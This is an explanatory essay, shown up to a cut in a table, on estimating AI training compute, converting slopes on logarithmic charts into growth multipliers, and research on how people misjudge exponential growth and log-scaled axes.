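# Extrapolating AI compute growth from straight lines on logarithmic charts

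## Reading a multiplier off a logarithmic chart

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well on a large body of examples. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's *training compute*. Among well-known models, training compute has grown severalfold every year since about 2010. People who forecast AI progress often start with compute, partly because it is easy to count. Algorithms and data also drive progress but are harder to track, as OpenAI noted in a 2018 analysis. Much of the current data on training compute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,200 models going back to 1950.

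Charts of training compute usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which anyone can extend to 2035 with a ruler. A line of ordinary steepness implies a million-fold or ten-million-fold increase within a decade, and a second line that looks almost the same can imply an increase nearly ten times larger. How credible either figure is depends on which models the line runs through, what a given multiple of compute achieves, and the chips, power and money that such growth would need. The first step is to convert the line's slope into a multiplier, which takes only school mathematics.

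### How one dot gets its height

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures its speed. Some papers use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is a rate multiplied by a time, like the kilowatt-hour. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines it as 10^15 × 24 × 3600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the amount of computation that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second does in one day.

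GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a convenient worked case because its makers published the inputs. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, start from 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they allow 6 operations per parameter per token. So:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

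With the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion, the product is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine sustaining 10^15 operations a second would have needed about ten years for this computation.

The 6 is about how many operations per parameter it takes to train on one token. When the model processes the token and makes its prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training procedure then runs backwards through the network to calculate how the error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value. Each of those two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4.

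This count leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the tokens before it. Brown and colleagues put attention at typically less than 10% of the total for the models they analysed. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds a fraction equal to the length of the text window divided by twelve times the network's width, which for GPT-3 is 2,048 / (12 × 12,288), or 1.4%.

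Other designs need other factors. T5, an earlier family of language models, sends each token through only half of its parameters, so Brown and colleagues use a factor of 3 for it, compared with 6 for GPT-3. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parts for any one token, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, counts only the active parts. It also counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. Some papers count it as one, and anyone who copies their figure without doubling it puts the dot at half its proper value.

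For several of the largest models, developers have published too little for a count of this kind. An estimator can instead multiply the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved, which is usually 30 to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI applies this method to ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose makers reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The calculation is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 0.3 is an assumption, and using 0.5 would raise the estimate by two thirds.

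Counting operations and multiplying out chip time usually give similar results when both are possible. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting and 0.0058 from chip time. For a much larger automated search for good network designs, it got 22 by counting and 31 from chip time. If the hardware is also secret, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the secret model's scores. When its researchers tested this method on held-out models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

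Each dot is a decent estimate of the order of magnitude, but not much more precise than that. OpenAI aimed only to be "correct within a factor 2-3", and within a factor of ten for models older than 2012. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% bounds of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, falls in the widest grade because its estimate rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Taken literally, that grade would mean GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could be anything from 7 × 10^23 to more than 6 × 10^26, which seems too wide a range. The grades are coarse, and in a separate list Epoch AI labels the same estimate merely "low-precision".

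Estimates for the same model can also differ between lists. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the 2025 model GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in its compute-trend data and at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3.3.

An error of a factor of 2 or 3 in a model's compute is hard to see on a printed chart. The notable models since 2010 in the Epoch AI trend data run from just under 10^14 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the axis must cover fourteen powers of ten. If the chart is 100 mm tall, each power of ten gets 7 mm. An error of a factor of 2 then shifts a dot by 2 mm, roughly the width of the dot, and a factor of 3 shifts it by a little over 3 mm. The scatter between models is far larger. A weather model from Google DeepMind and the chatbot model Grok 4 came out within a month of each other in the summer of 2025 and lie 34 mm apart.

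### Three models on two axes

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run in the Epoch AI record, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure is uncertain because Epoch AI derived it, along with an estimate of 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, largely from public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. Assuming it is right, we can plot Grok 4 with GPT-3 and GPT-4 on two charts, each again 100 mm tall. One has a linear axis from zero to Grok 4's compute, and the other has a logarithmic axis from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP.

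| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.06 mm | 12 mm |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 mm | 58 mm |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 100 mm | 92 mm |

On the linear axis, GPT-3 stands at 0.06% of the height, which is less than the thickness of the line at the bottom of the chart. The hundreds of models before GPT-4 in the Epoch AI trend data, which span a decade, would all lie within the lowest millimetre. The linear chart is accurate, but readers can only tell apart models from the last two or three years.

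A linear axis also makes any steady exponential appear to turn sharply upward near the end of the chart, whatever the end date. On a chart ending in March 2023 with GPT-4 at the top, GPT-3 sits at 1.5% of the height, and compute seems to surge around 2022. On a chart ending in July 2025, GPT-4 sits at only 4% of the height, and the surge seems to come in 2024. The growth rate need not have changed between the two dates.

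Logarithmic axes remove the illusion and also show when the growth rate changes, because the line bends. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) plots 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 this way. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21.3 months, roughly in step with Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. From 2010 on, it doubled every 5.7 months for all but the very largest systems. The second line is a little less than four times as steep as the first, but over a decade the first implies a 50-fold increase and the second a 2.2-million-fold one. A linear chart of the same data would not show the change in 2010, because all the values near that date would be too close to zero to tell apart.

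A line can also become less steep. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates, reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. (These are quarterly sales across the whole market, not training compute.) Both rates curve upwards on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the slope visibly drops by about half. Extending the 2023 slope for ten years gives a 60-million-fold increase, while extending the later slope gives a 9,500-fold increase.

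On a logarithmic axis, however, heights are not proportional to amounts. GPT-4 stands 46 mm above GPT-3 in the logarithmic version of the table, and Grok 4 only 34 mm above GPT-4, although the second step added 23 times as many operations as the first. Estimating how much electricity or money the latest step took requires converting the heights back to amounts. The logarithmic axis is the right choice for reading the growth rate, which an extrapolation carries forward.

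### From slope to multiplier

Let C0 be the training compute at the start, g the growth factor (the number by which compute multiplies each year), and t the time in years. Constant exponential growth means

C(t) = C0 × g^t

Taking logarithms to base ten on both sides gives

log10 C(t) = log10 C0 + t × log10 g

The right-hand side is a constant plus t times another constant, which is a straight line. Its slope is

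b = log10 g

and b has a direct meaning: it is the number of powers of ten that the line climbs in a year. Researchers call a power of ten an order of magnitude, or OOM, and quote slopes in OOM a year. To get back from slope to growth factor, raise ten to the slope:

g = 10^b

The doubling time is the T for which g^T = 2. Taking logarithms again, T × b = log10 2 = 0.301, so T = 0.301 / b years, or

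doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / b = 3.61 / b

And the implied multiplier, the total factor of increase over ten years, is

g^10 = 10^(10b)

The multiplier over H years is 10^(H × b), where b is the slope of the line in powers of ten per year.

The dashboard just mentioned can be used to check these conversions, because Epoch AI gives the compute growth of frontier language models (there, the five largest at any time) in all three units, as 5 times a year since 2020, 0.7 OOM a year, and a doubling every 5.2 months. The three figures agree, since the logarithm of 5 is 0.699 and 3.61 / 0.699 is 5.2. The dashboard also gives the total increase since 2020 as about 10,000-fold, or four powers of ten. At 0.7 OOM a year, that increase would take 5.7 years, which is consistent with the 2020 start. If the trend continued for ten years, compute would grow by a factor of 5^10, or 9,765,625.

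Doubling times make mental arithmetic easy because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand. A quantity that quadruples every year doubles every six months. Over a decade it doubles twenty times, which multiplies it by a thousand twice, or about a million.

| Growth factor per year | Slope (OOM a year) | Doubling time | Ten-year multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.1 months | about 9,500 |
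| 3.3x | 0.52 | 7.0 months | about 150,000 |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1.05 million |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 9.8 million |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10 billion |
| 11.5x | 1.06 | 3.4 months | about 42 billion |

Most of these rows match published rates. The 2.5x row is the recent growth in new chip capacity. Epoch AI recommends 4 to 5 times a year as the summary figure for growth in training compute, for both notable models and frontier models. The last two rows both describe the trend that OpenAI found in models from 2012 onwards, which it summarised as a doubling every 3.4 months and, more loosely, as a factor of 10 each year.

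The first column runs from 2.5 to 11.5, a ratio of less than five, while the last column runs from thousands to tens of billions. Raising the first column's figures to the tenth power widens the gap this much, which makes the ten-year multiplier a poor way to compare two trends. The slopes in the second column, 0.40 and 1.06, give a much fairer sense of how different the lines look and how far apart the measurements behind them are.

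### How small changes in slope become large ones

If the lines for the 4x and 5x rows start from the same point, after ten years the first has risen 6.02 powers of ten and the second 6.99. The gap of 0.97 of a power of ten is under 7 mm on the 100 mm chart with fourteen powers of ten, but it represents a difference in compute of (5/4)^10, or 9.3 times. If both lines started from Grok 4, they would reach about 5 × 10^32 and 5 × 10^33 FLOP in 2035.

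The general rule follows from the formulas. If two slopes differ by Δb, their multipliers over H years differ by a factor of 10^(H × Δb). Over ten years:

- a difference of 0.03 OOM a year doubles the multiplier or halves it;
- a difference of 0.1 OOM a year changes it tenfold.

Raising the annual growth factor g by 1% raises the ten-year multiplier by about 10%. The length of the extrapolation matters as much as the slope. Lines growing 4x and 5x a year differ by a factor of 3.1 after five years and 1.6 after two, and a factor of 1.6 is within the usual error of a single point on the chart.

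This sensitivity is especially easy to miss when growth is given as a doubling time, because the numbers are so small. Changing the doubling time from 3.4 months to 3.5, a difference of three days, reduces the number of doublings in a decade from 35.3 to 34.3 and halves the multiplier from 42 billion to 21 billion. A factor of 10 each year, which is a looser but still fair summary of the same line, gives 10 billion.

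Rounding the slope can by itself distort the multiplier. Sevilla and colleagues list each slope to one decimal place next to a more precise doubling time. Their trend before 2010 has a slope of "0.2 OOMs/year" and a doubling time of 21.3 months. Over ten years, a slope of exactly 0.2 gives a multiplier of 100, while doubling every 21.3 months gives about 50. For the period after 2010, they list 0.6 OOM a year and 5.7 months, which give ten-year multipliers of 1 million and about 2.2 million. Both columns are correct as printed, but a slope rounded to one decimal place can be off by up to 0.05 OOM a year in either direction. Over a decade, the highest multiplier in that range is ten times the lowest. The doubling time, or a slope with at least two decimal places, gives a more accurate multiplier.

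A similar gap occurs within one of the Epoch AI pages, where the headline gives compute growth for notable models as 4.4 times a year and the table of regression results gives 4.7. Over ten years, these rates produce multipliers of 2.7 million and 5.3 million. For frontier language models, Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 5 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. That is a fairly tight measurement of an annual rate, but the ten-year multipliers at its two ends are 1 million and 60 million.

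The multiplier is still meaningful. Even the low end of that interval is a million-fold increase, and no plausible misreading of the slope would reduce it to a hundred-fold one. But the arithmetic doesn't justify quoting a ten-year figure to two digits, or treating a tenfold disagreement between two forecasters as fundamental, since they may simply have used slopes of 0.6 and 0.7.

### Reading a slope with a ruler

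Many charts appear in print or on slides without their equation. Two points and a ruler are enough to recover it.

The first step is to find the scale of each axis. On the vertical axis, the distance between two labelled values divided by the number of powers of ten between them gives the length of one power of ten. On the horizontal axis, the same method gives the length of one year. Chart software often skips labels, so adjacent labels may be more than one power of ten apart. In the chart by Sevilla and colleagues, the vertical labels near the top are 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24, so each step is a factor of a hundred. Someone who takes it for a factor of ten will halve the slope, which replaces the multiplier with its square root. For the trend after 2010, that gives about 1,500 instead of 2.2 million.

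Next, the reader marks two points on the line itself, as far apart as possible, and measures the rise and run between them. If each power of ten spans 10 mm on the vertical axis, each year spans 10 mm on the horizontal axis, and the line climbs 70 mm over a run of 100 mm, then it rises 7 powers of ten in 10 years, so b = 0.7. The annual growth factor is 10^0.7, or about 5, and the ten-year multiplier is 10^7.

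The midpoint between the gridlines for 10^23 and 10^24 is √10 times the lower value, or about 3.16 × 10^23, and GPT-3 sits almost exactly there. A reader used to linear axes would expect the midpoint to be 5.5 × 10^23.

The line's angle doesn't show the growth rate without the scales of the axes. On the chart just described, a line for growth of 5 times a year rises at 35 degrees to the horizontal, and a line for 4 times a year rises at 31 degrees. Stretching the chart to twice its width lowers the 5x line to 19 degrees without changing the data.

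A measurement error changes the multiplier more when the two points are closer together. If they are ten years apart, misreading one of them by 1 mm changes the slope by 0.01 OOM a year and the ten-year multiplier by about a quarter. If they are three years apart, the same error more than doubles the ten-year multiplier or cuts it to less than half.

The method also works on dots with no line drawn through them, but any error in the dots then carries into the result. GPT-3 and Grok 4 are 5.1 years and 3.21 powers of ten apart, which gives b = 0.63, a growth factor of 4.2, a doubling time of 5.8 months and a ten-year multiplier of 1.9 million. The result depends on which pair of dots is used. GPT-3 and GPT-4 give a growth factor of 4.5 and a ten-year multiplier of 3.5 million, while GPT-4 and Grok 4 give a growth factor of 3.9 and a multiplier of about 870,000, about a quarter of that. The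 difference is hard to see on a chart drawn at 10 mm to a power of ten, where GPT-4 lies less than 1 mm above the straight line from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

Errors in the compute estimates affect the multiplier more. A ten-year multiplier from two dots 5.1 years apart is the ratio of the dots raised to the power 10 / 5.1, or nearly squared, so any error in a dot is nearly squared too. If Grok 4 actually took three times as much compute as estimated, the multiplier rises from 1.9 million to 16 million. If it took a third as much, the multiplier falls to about 220,000. Both cases are within the ordinary margin of error for estimates of training compute. A line fitted to many models is less sensitive to errors in single dots because they partly cancel, provided they are not all in the same direction.

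## How people misjudge exponential growth and logarithmic charts

Most people who look at a chart don't use the formulas above to turn its slope into a multiplier. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge exponential growth without calculating it, and they have found two errors. People underestimate exponential growth when they see it as a list of numbers or as a curve on a linear axis, and they misjudge how large the amounts are when the axis is logarithmic. Both errors can make growth seem smaller than it is, so they are easy to confuse, but a logarithmic axis may reduce the first error while causing the second.

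### Underestimating exponential growth

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran what seems to be the first published experiment on how people misjudge exponential growth in 1975. Participants saw yearly figures, starting in 1970, that grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, and had to predict the figure for 1979. Continuing the series gives e^10, or about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half of that.

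*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that a simple model fitted people's answers well. In this model, people compound the growth but use far too low a growth factor. If the true factor is e^b, they behave roughly as if it were e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For the 1975 series, a β of 0.2 turns growth of 172% a year into growth of 22% a year. If the same β held for training compute that grows fivefold each year, people would expect a 25-fold increase over ten years instead of a ten-million-fold one. Whether it would hold for such a series is a guess. But in this model the mistake lies in judging the growth rate, and a reader who takes the rate from the slope of a line on a logarithmic chart doesn't have to judge it.

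Longer series did not improve the extrapolations, according to the 1978 paper. Growth can also be presented as a decline, for example by giving hectares per person instead of persons per hectare. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors with falling series, in both numbers and graphs. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants who saw numbers extrapolated them correctly.

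People also underestimate much slower exponential growth. Econlib (2009) cites an experiment from the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in which the correct answer was an increase of 238.64%, equivalent to growth of 5% a year for 25 years. About 90% of the participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15% gave an answer between half and twice the true value. Experts underestimated less than other people did.

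Economists call this exponential growth bias, which Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them intuitively. They used household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which interviewers asked what a $1,000 purchase would cost in total if paid for in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that total implied. Someone who says $1,200 may well put the rate at 20%. The actual annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer repays part of the debt every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, add from the same research that these households had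 lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to income, as the theory predicts. These are correlations, but they suggest that the bias affects real financial decisions.

Experiments like these count an answer as wrong if it is lower than continued exponential growth would give. This is fair for a loan, where the contract fixes the rate, but less fair for a series like the one from 1975, because a participant could reasonably expect growth of 2.7 times a year to slow down. The bias is therefore a good reason to distrust a gut feeling that a ten-million-fold increase in compute is too large to be plausible, but it is not evidence that the increase will happen.

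### Misreading a logarithmic axis

Much of the evidence on how people read logarithmic axes comes from the spring of 2020, when newspapers printed COVID-19 curves on both logarithmic and linear axes. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents the curve of total US deaths up to 18 April. They randomly assigned 1,087 to see it on a logarithmic axis and 987 on a linear one. They asked participants in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more, then asked a similar question about an invented disease. They also asked for a forecast of total US deaths one week ahead. The actual total was 54,256.

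| | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, COVID-19 deaths | 41% | 84% |
| Correct answer, invented disease | 10% | 92% |
| Mean forecast of deaths | 71,250 | 63,429 |
| Forecasts within the accurate range | 30% | 41% |

(The accurate range is the 95% interval of a standard statistical forecast, 49,203 to 62,559 deaths. The percentages in the second and fourth rows follow from the paper's regression coefficients.)

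A score of 10% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the logarithmic group must have misread the chart in the same way. They probably compared how far the curve rose on the page in each period. When a curve on a logarithmic axis starts to flatten, it rises less in the later period even if that period adds more deaths. Readers of compute charts can make the same mistake about the step from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

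People also don't seem to notice their mistakes. The two groups in this experiment were about equally confident in their answers, and *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) likewise reports that people grossly underestimate exponential growth and are overconfident.

The forecasts are harder to interpret. Both groups' forecasts were too high on average, by 31% in the logarithmic group and 17% in the linear group. In a blog article, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), the same team suggests that the higher figure at the top of the logarithmic axis served as an anchor. A reader replied that this axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, and that linear charts make it easy to compare two nearby slopes. He suspected that the logarithmic group might do better on a forecast four weeks ahead, and the team conceded that it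 couldn't rule this out. His objection matters more for compute, where forecasts run for years.

Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, ran a longer series of experiments with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their clearest result was that participants rated growth and danger lower when the axis was logarithmic. In one experiment, 265 participants rated the growth of COVID-19 cases on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.3 on a linear axis and 4.48 on a logarithmic one. Ratings of danger differed less, at 5.85 on the linear axis and 5.67 on the logarithmic one. Two larger experiments, with 891 and 739 participants, also found lower ratings of both on the logarithmic axis.

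The angle of the line may be part of the reason. In Ryan and Evers's comparison of logarithmic charts, participants rated growth lower when the curve was levelling off than when it was straight. The two sets of charts came from different countries at different stages of their outbreaks, so the result is only suggestive. If angle matters, stretching a compute chart sideways would make the same growth seem slower.

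Explaining the axis helped a little. A video of under two minutes on logarithmic charts narrowed the gap in growth ratings but didn't close it. In another experiment, Ryan and Evers explained linear and logarithmic charts to participants at the end, and only 43% could then identify the main feature of a logarithmic chart.

In the same series, most forecasts were too low on either type of axis. For real case curves, 77% of forecasts one to ten days ahead were too low, as were 72% for an invented country whose cases followed an exact exponential. Ryan and Evers report larger errors on the logarithmic axis in both experiments, but their preregistered tests showed no significant difference. The logarithmic axis made overestimates more common with the real curves and less common with the invented one, so these results don't clearly show that it consistently pushes forecasts up or down. Numeracy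 seems to matter more. For the invented country, each additional correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with an error about 1,600 cases smaller, while the logarithmic axis added about 900 cases to the error.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a position or by naming a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones, though less so on a logarithmic axis. In experiments where people drew the continuation of steep exponential growth by hand, their forecasts were also clearly too low on a linear axis and better on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic axis probably helps because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people extend well. Saying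 how many more deaths or operations the line represents is a different task, and the logarithmic group in the US experiment did badly at it.

Scientific training does not remove the problem. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, found logarithmic axes in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. They then tested how well ecologists read such axes, using a survey link that the Ecological Society of America sent to about 8,000 addresses. Nearly 1,000 people responded, and they read graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. The survey's logarithmic graphs all had two logarithmic axes, according to *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, an account of how the survey came about. A chart of compute over time has a logarithmic axis for compute and a linear one for calendar years, so the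 ecologists' difficulties may not fully apply to it.

Whether the choice of axis changes what people want done is much less certain. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020 for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020). One group saw the national case curve on a linear axis, another on a logarithmic axis, and a control group saw no chart. All three gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work. Support was already so high, with 54% choosing 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, that a chart could hardly have raised it. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen plenty of both kinds of chart.

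This does not contradict the finding that people misread logarithmic axes, because respondents in the Canadian survey weren't asked to read the chart. It does seem to conflict with Romano and colleagues' conclusion from the US experiment that the axis alters policy preferences, but in the raw comparison their two groups did not differ significantly on any policy question, and the difference in worry fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.08). The policy differences emerged only after they adjusted for other variables, including whether a respondent had read the graph correctly. The axis strongly affects whether people read the graph correctly, so adjusting for this can distort the comparison. The two datasets agree better on attitudes than the papers' titles suggest, but the question remains open because Ryan and Evers did find less support for strict measures among people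 who saw the logarithmic axis.

### Opposite complaints about the same chart

Some critics say that logarithmic charts make readers underestimate future growth, because a million-fold increase looks like a gentle slope. Others say that the charts make implausible growth look routine, because anyone can extend the line for another ten years without noticing that this means a million times more computation.

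The growth and danger ratings that Ryan and Evers collected are the best evidence for the first complaint. The misread deaths curve supports it too, since readers who think the latest period added less than the one before will conclude that growth is slowing. The forecasts support it less, because in the experiment with 265 participants, 61% of forecasts on the logarithmic axis were too low, compared with 76% on the linear one. People who worry that the public underrates exponential growth would not clearly gain by switching to linear charts.

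Evidence for the second complaint is more indirect, because none of these experiments asked whether a long extension of a line seemed plausible. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extend straight lines accurately, but people also misjudge the amounts on a logarithmic axis. Someone who does both could extend the compute line to 5 × 10^33 FLOP in 2035 without finding that figure unusual. This is an inference from two sets of results, and nobody appears to have tested it.

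The same error can produce both complaints. A reader who underestimates the amount at the far end of the line will be surprised if the growth continues, and will have accepted a forecast too easily if it doesn't. Experiments on perception can't settle whether the growth will continue, which people who make the first complaint usually expect and people who make the second usually doubt.

The experiments also cover much shorter extrapolations than those made for AI compute. The COVID-19 forecasts ran for ten days at most, and US deaths rose by only 39% in the week that Romano and colleagues asked about. Most participants were members of the public, and few, if any, were professional forecasters. No experiment found so far used a chart of AI compute. A forecaster who calculates the multiplier avoids most of these mistakes, but people who only see the finished chart may still make them.

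Romano and colleagues recommend using linear axes for the public, or at least showing linear and logarithmic charts side by side. A linear axis hides most of the history of training compute, so printing the implied multiplier next to the line seems a better remedy for compute charts, though it is also untested.

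## Which models and years are fitted, and how wide the error is

A forecaster who calculates the multiplier still needs a slope, and published slopes for training compute vary widely. In a study of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth factors between 3.3 and 9.5 a year from a single database. Over ten years, the lowest factor gives a 150,000-fold increase and the highest a six-billion-fold increase. The fitting method was essentially the same for each estimate, so the differences come from which models and years each fit included and whether it allowed the slope to change.

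### From dots to a slope

The standard method is log-linear regression. Each model contributes two numbers, its release date x in years and the logarithm of its training compute, y = log10 C. The method finds the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots as small as possible. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages, the slope of that line is

b = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)²

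Because y is a logarithm, a model with ten times the compute the line implies counts as much in the fit as a model with a tenth of it.

The earliest and latest models have the most influence on the slope, because the factor (x − x̄) is largest in size for them. Fitting just GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 gives a slope of 0.63 OOM a year, or growth of 4.2 times a year. GPT-4's release date is close to the average of the three, so a tenfold error in its compute would change the ten-year multiplier by a third at most. The same error in Grok 4's compute would change the multiplier 78-fold. A fit to hundreds of models depends much less on any one of them, but the newest models still affect the slope more than those in the middle, and their compute is often the least well known.

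Epoch AI measures the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It randomly draws a sample as large as the original list of models, with some models repeated and others left out, and fits the line again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% confidence interval. A typical notable model lies about 1.8 powers of ten (a factor of 60) from the line, but the study had 333 models, so the average trend is much more certain than any single point.

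### One database, seven slopes

The table gives the 2024 study's main results as ten-year multipliers. "Top ten" means models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released.

| Models in the fit | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year (interval) | Ten-year multiplier | Multiplier at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 1.3 million | 480,000 to 4.2 million |
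| All notable models | from February 2022 | 4.4x (1.5–11.8) | 2.7 million | 58 to 52 billion |
| Top ten | from 2010 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 17 million | 8 million to 36 million |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 1.7 million | 370,000 to 8 million |
| Top ten, with them | after 2018 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) | 150,000 | 30,000 to 1.3 million |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | 6 billion | 490 million to 73 billion |
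| Top ten language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 9.8 million | 82,000 to 430 million |

(The study labels some of its intervals 90% in one place and 80% in another, including the one in the last row, so the exact level is uncertain.)

The row for notable language models is the easiest to explain, because these models were catching up with the frontier. In 2017 they were small compared with the largest systems in other fields, but they had caught up by about 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. A group that starts below the frontier has to grow faster than the frontier to reach it, but can't keep doing so afterwards. If language models grew 9.5-fold a year for a decade after catching up, while the top ten grew 4.2-fold, they would end up some 3,500 times larger than the frontier, which is impossible because the frontier includes them. Epoch AI therefore recommends the later figure of 5.0-fold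 a year for language models at the frontier.

The criteria for a "notable" model also affect the slope. A model qualifies if it appears in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, sets a record on a well-known benchmark, has historical importance, or runs in a widely used product. Sevilla and colleagues point out that adding little-cited models would lower the line without changing its slope, unless they were spread unevenly across the years. An uneven spread is likely because, as Epoch AI notes in its forecast of model counts, models far below the frontier are less likely to meet the criteria or have public documentation. If the list leaves out more small models in recent years than in early ones, the line will be steeper than the trend for AI models in general.

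For the largest models, the definition of "frontier" affects the slope more than the length of the list does. Growth stays between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year when the list includes five or twenty models instead of ten. The 2022 analysis used another reasonable definition, which counted a model as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time, on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI reports that this rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year when applied to the same 2024 data and years, from 2010 onwards. The ten-year multiplier is then 480,000 instead of 17 million.

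Fits to narrower samples quickly become too uncertain to give a useful ten-year figure. Compute for OpenAI's top models grew 5.3-fold a year, with an interval from 2.5 to 10.2. For its five flagship GPT models alone, the rate is 10.9-fold, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6. Over a decade, the low end of that last interval gives a million-fold increase and the high end nearly 10^18-fold.

A short period has a similar effect. Notable models since February 2022 give an estimate of 4.4 times a year, but the lower end of the interval is 1.5, about the pace of the decades before 2010, so the interval barely excludes a return to the old trend. The period is only about a sixth as long as the one from 2010, which by itself makes the slope roughly six times less precise. Epoch AI takes the estimate's closeness to the long-run rate as a sign that the trend has held, which seems more than the data can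 support.

### A line, a kink or a jump

A slope "after 2018" presupposes that the trend changed around then. Epoch AI tested this by fitting four shapes to each sample:

- a single straight line on the logarithmic axis;
- a kinked line, made of two straight segments that meet at a break date;
- a line with a jump, whose later segment may start higher or lower than the earlier one ended;
- hyperbolic growth, in which the growth factor itself keeps rising, so that the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis.

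A kinked line always fits its own data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for them:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted shape. A lower BIC is better. With 333 models, ln n is 5.8, so an extra parameter improves the BIC only if it lowers the last term by more than 5.8. Only differences in BIC matter, and statisticians usually regard a difference of ten as strong evidence.

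Cross-validation checks prediction more directly. It splits the models into ten groups, fits the shape to nine of them, measures the squared error on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. The next table gives the BIC, followed by the average cross-validation error in brackets.

| Sample | Straight line | Kink | Jump | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
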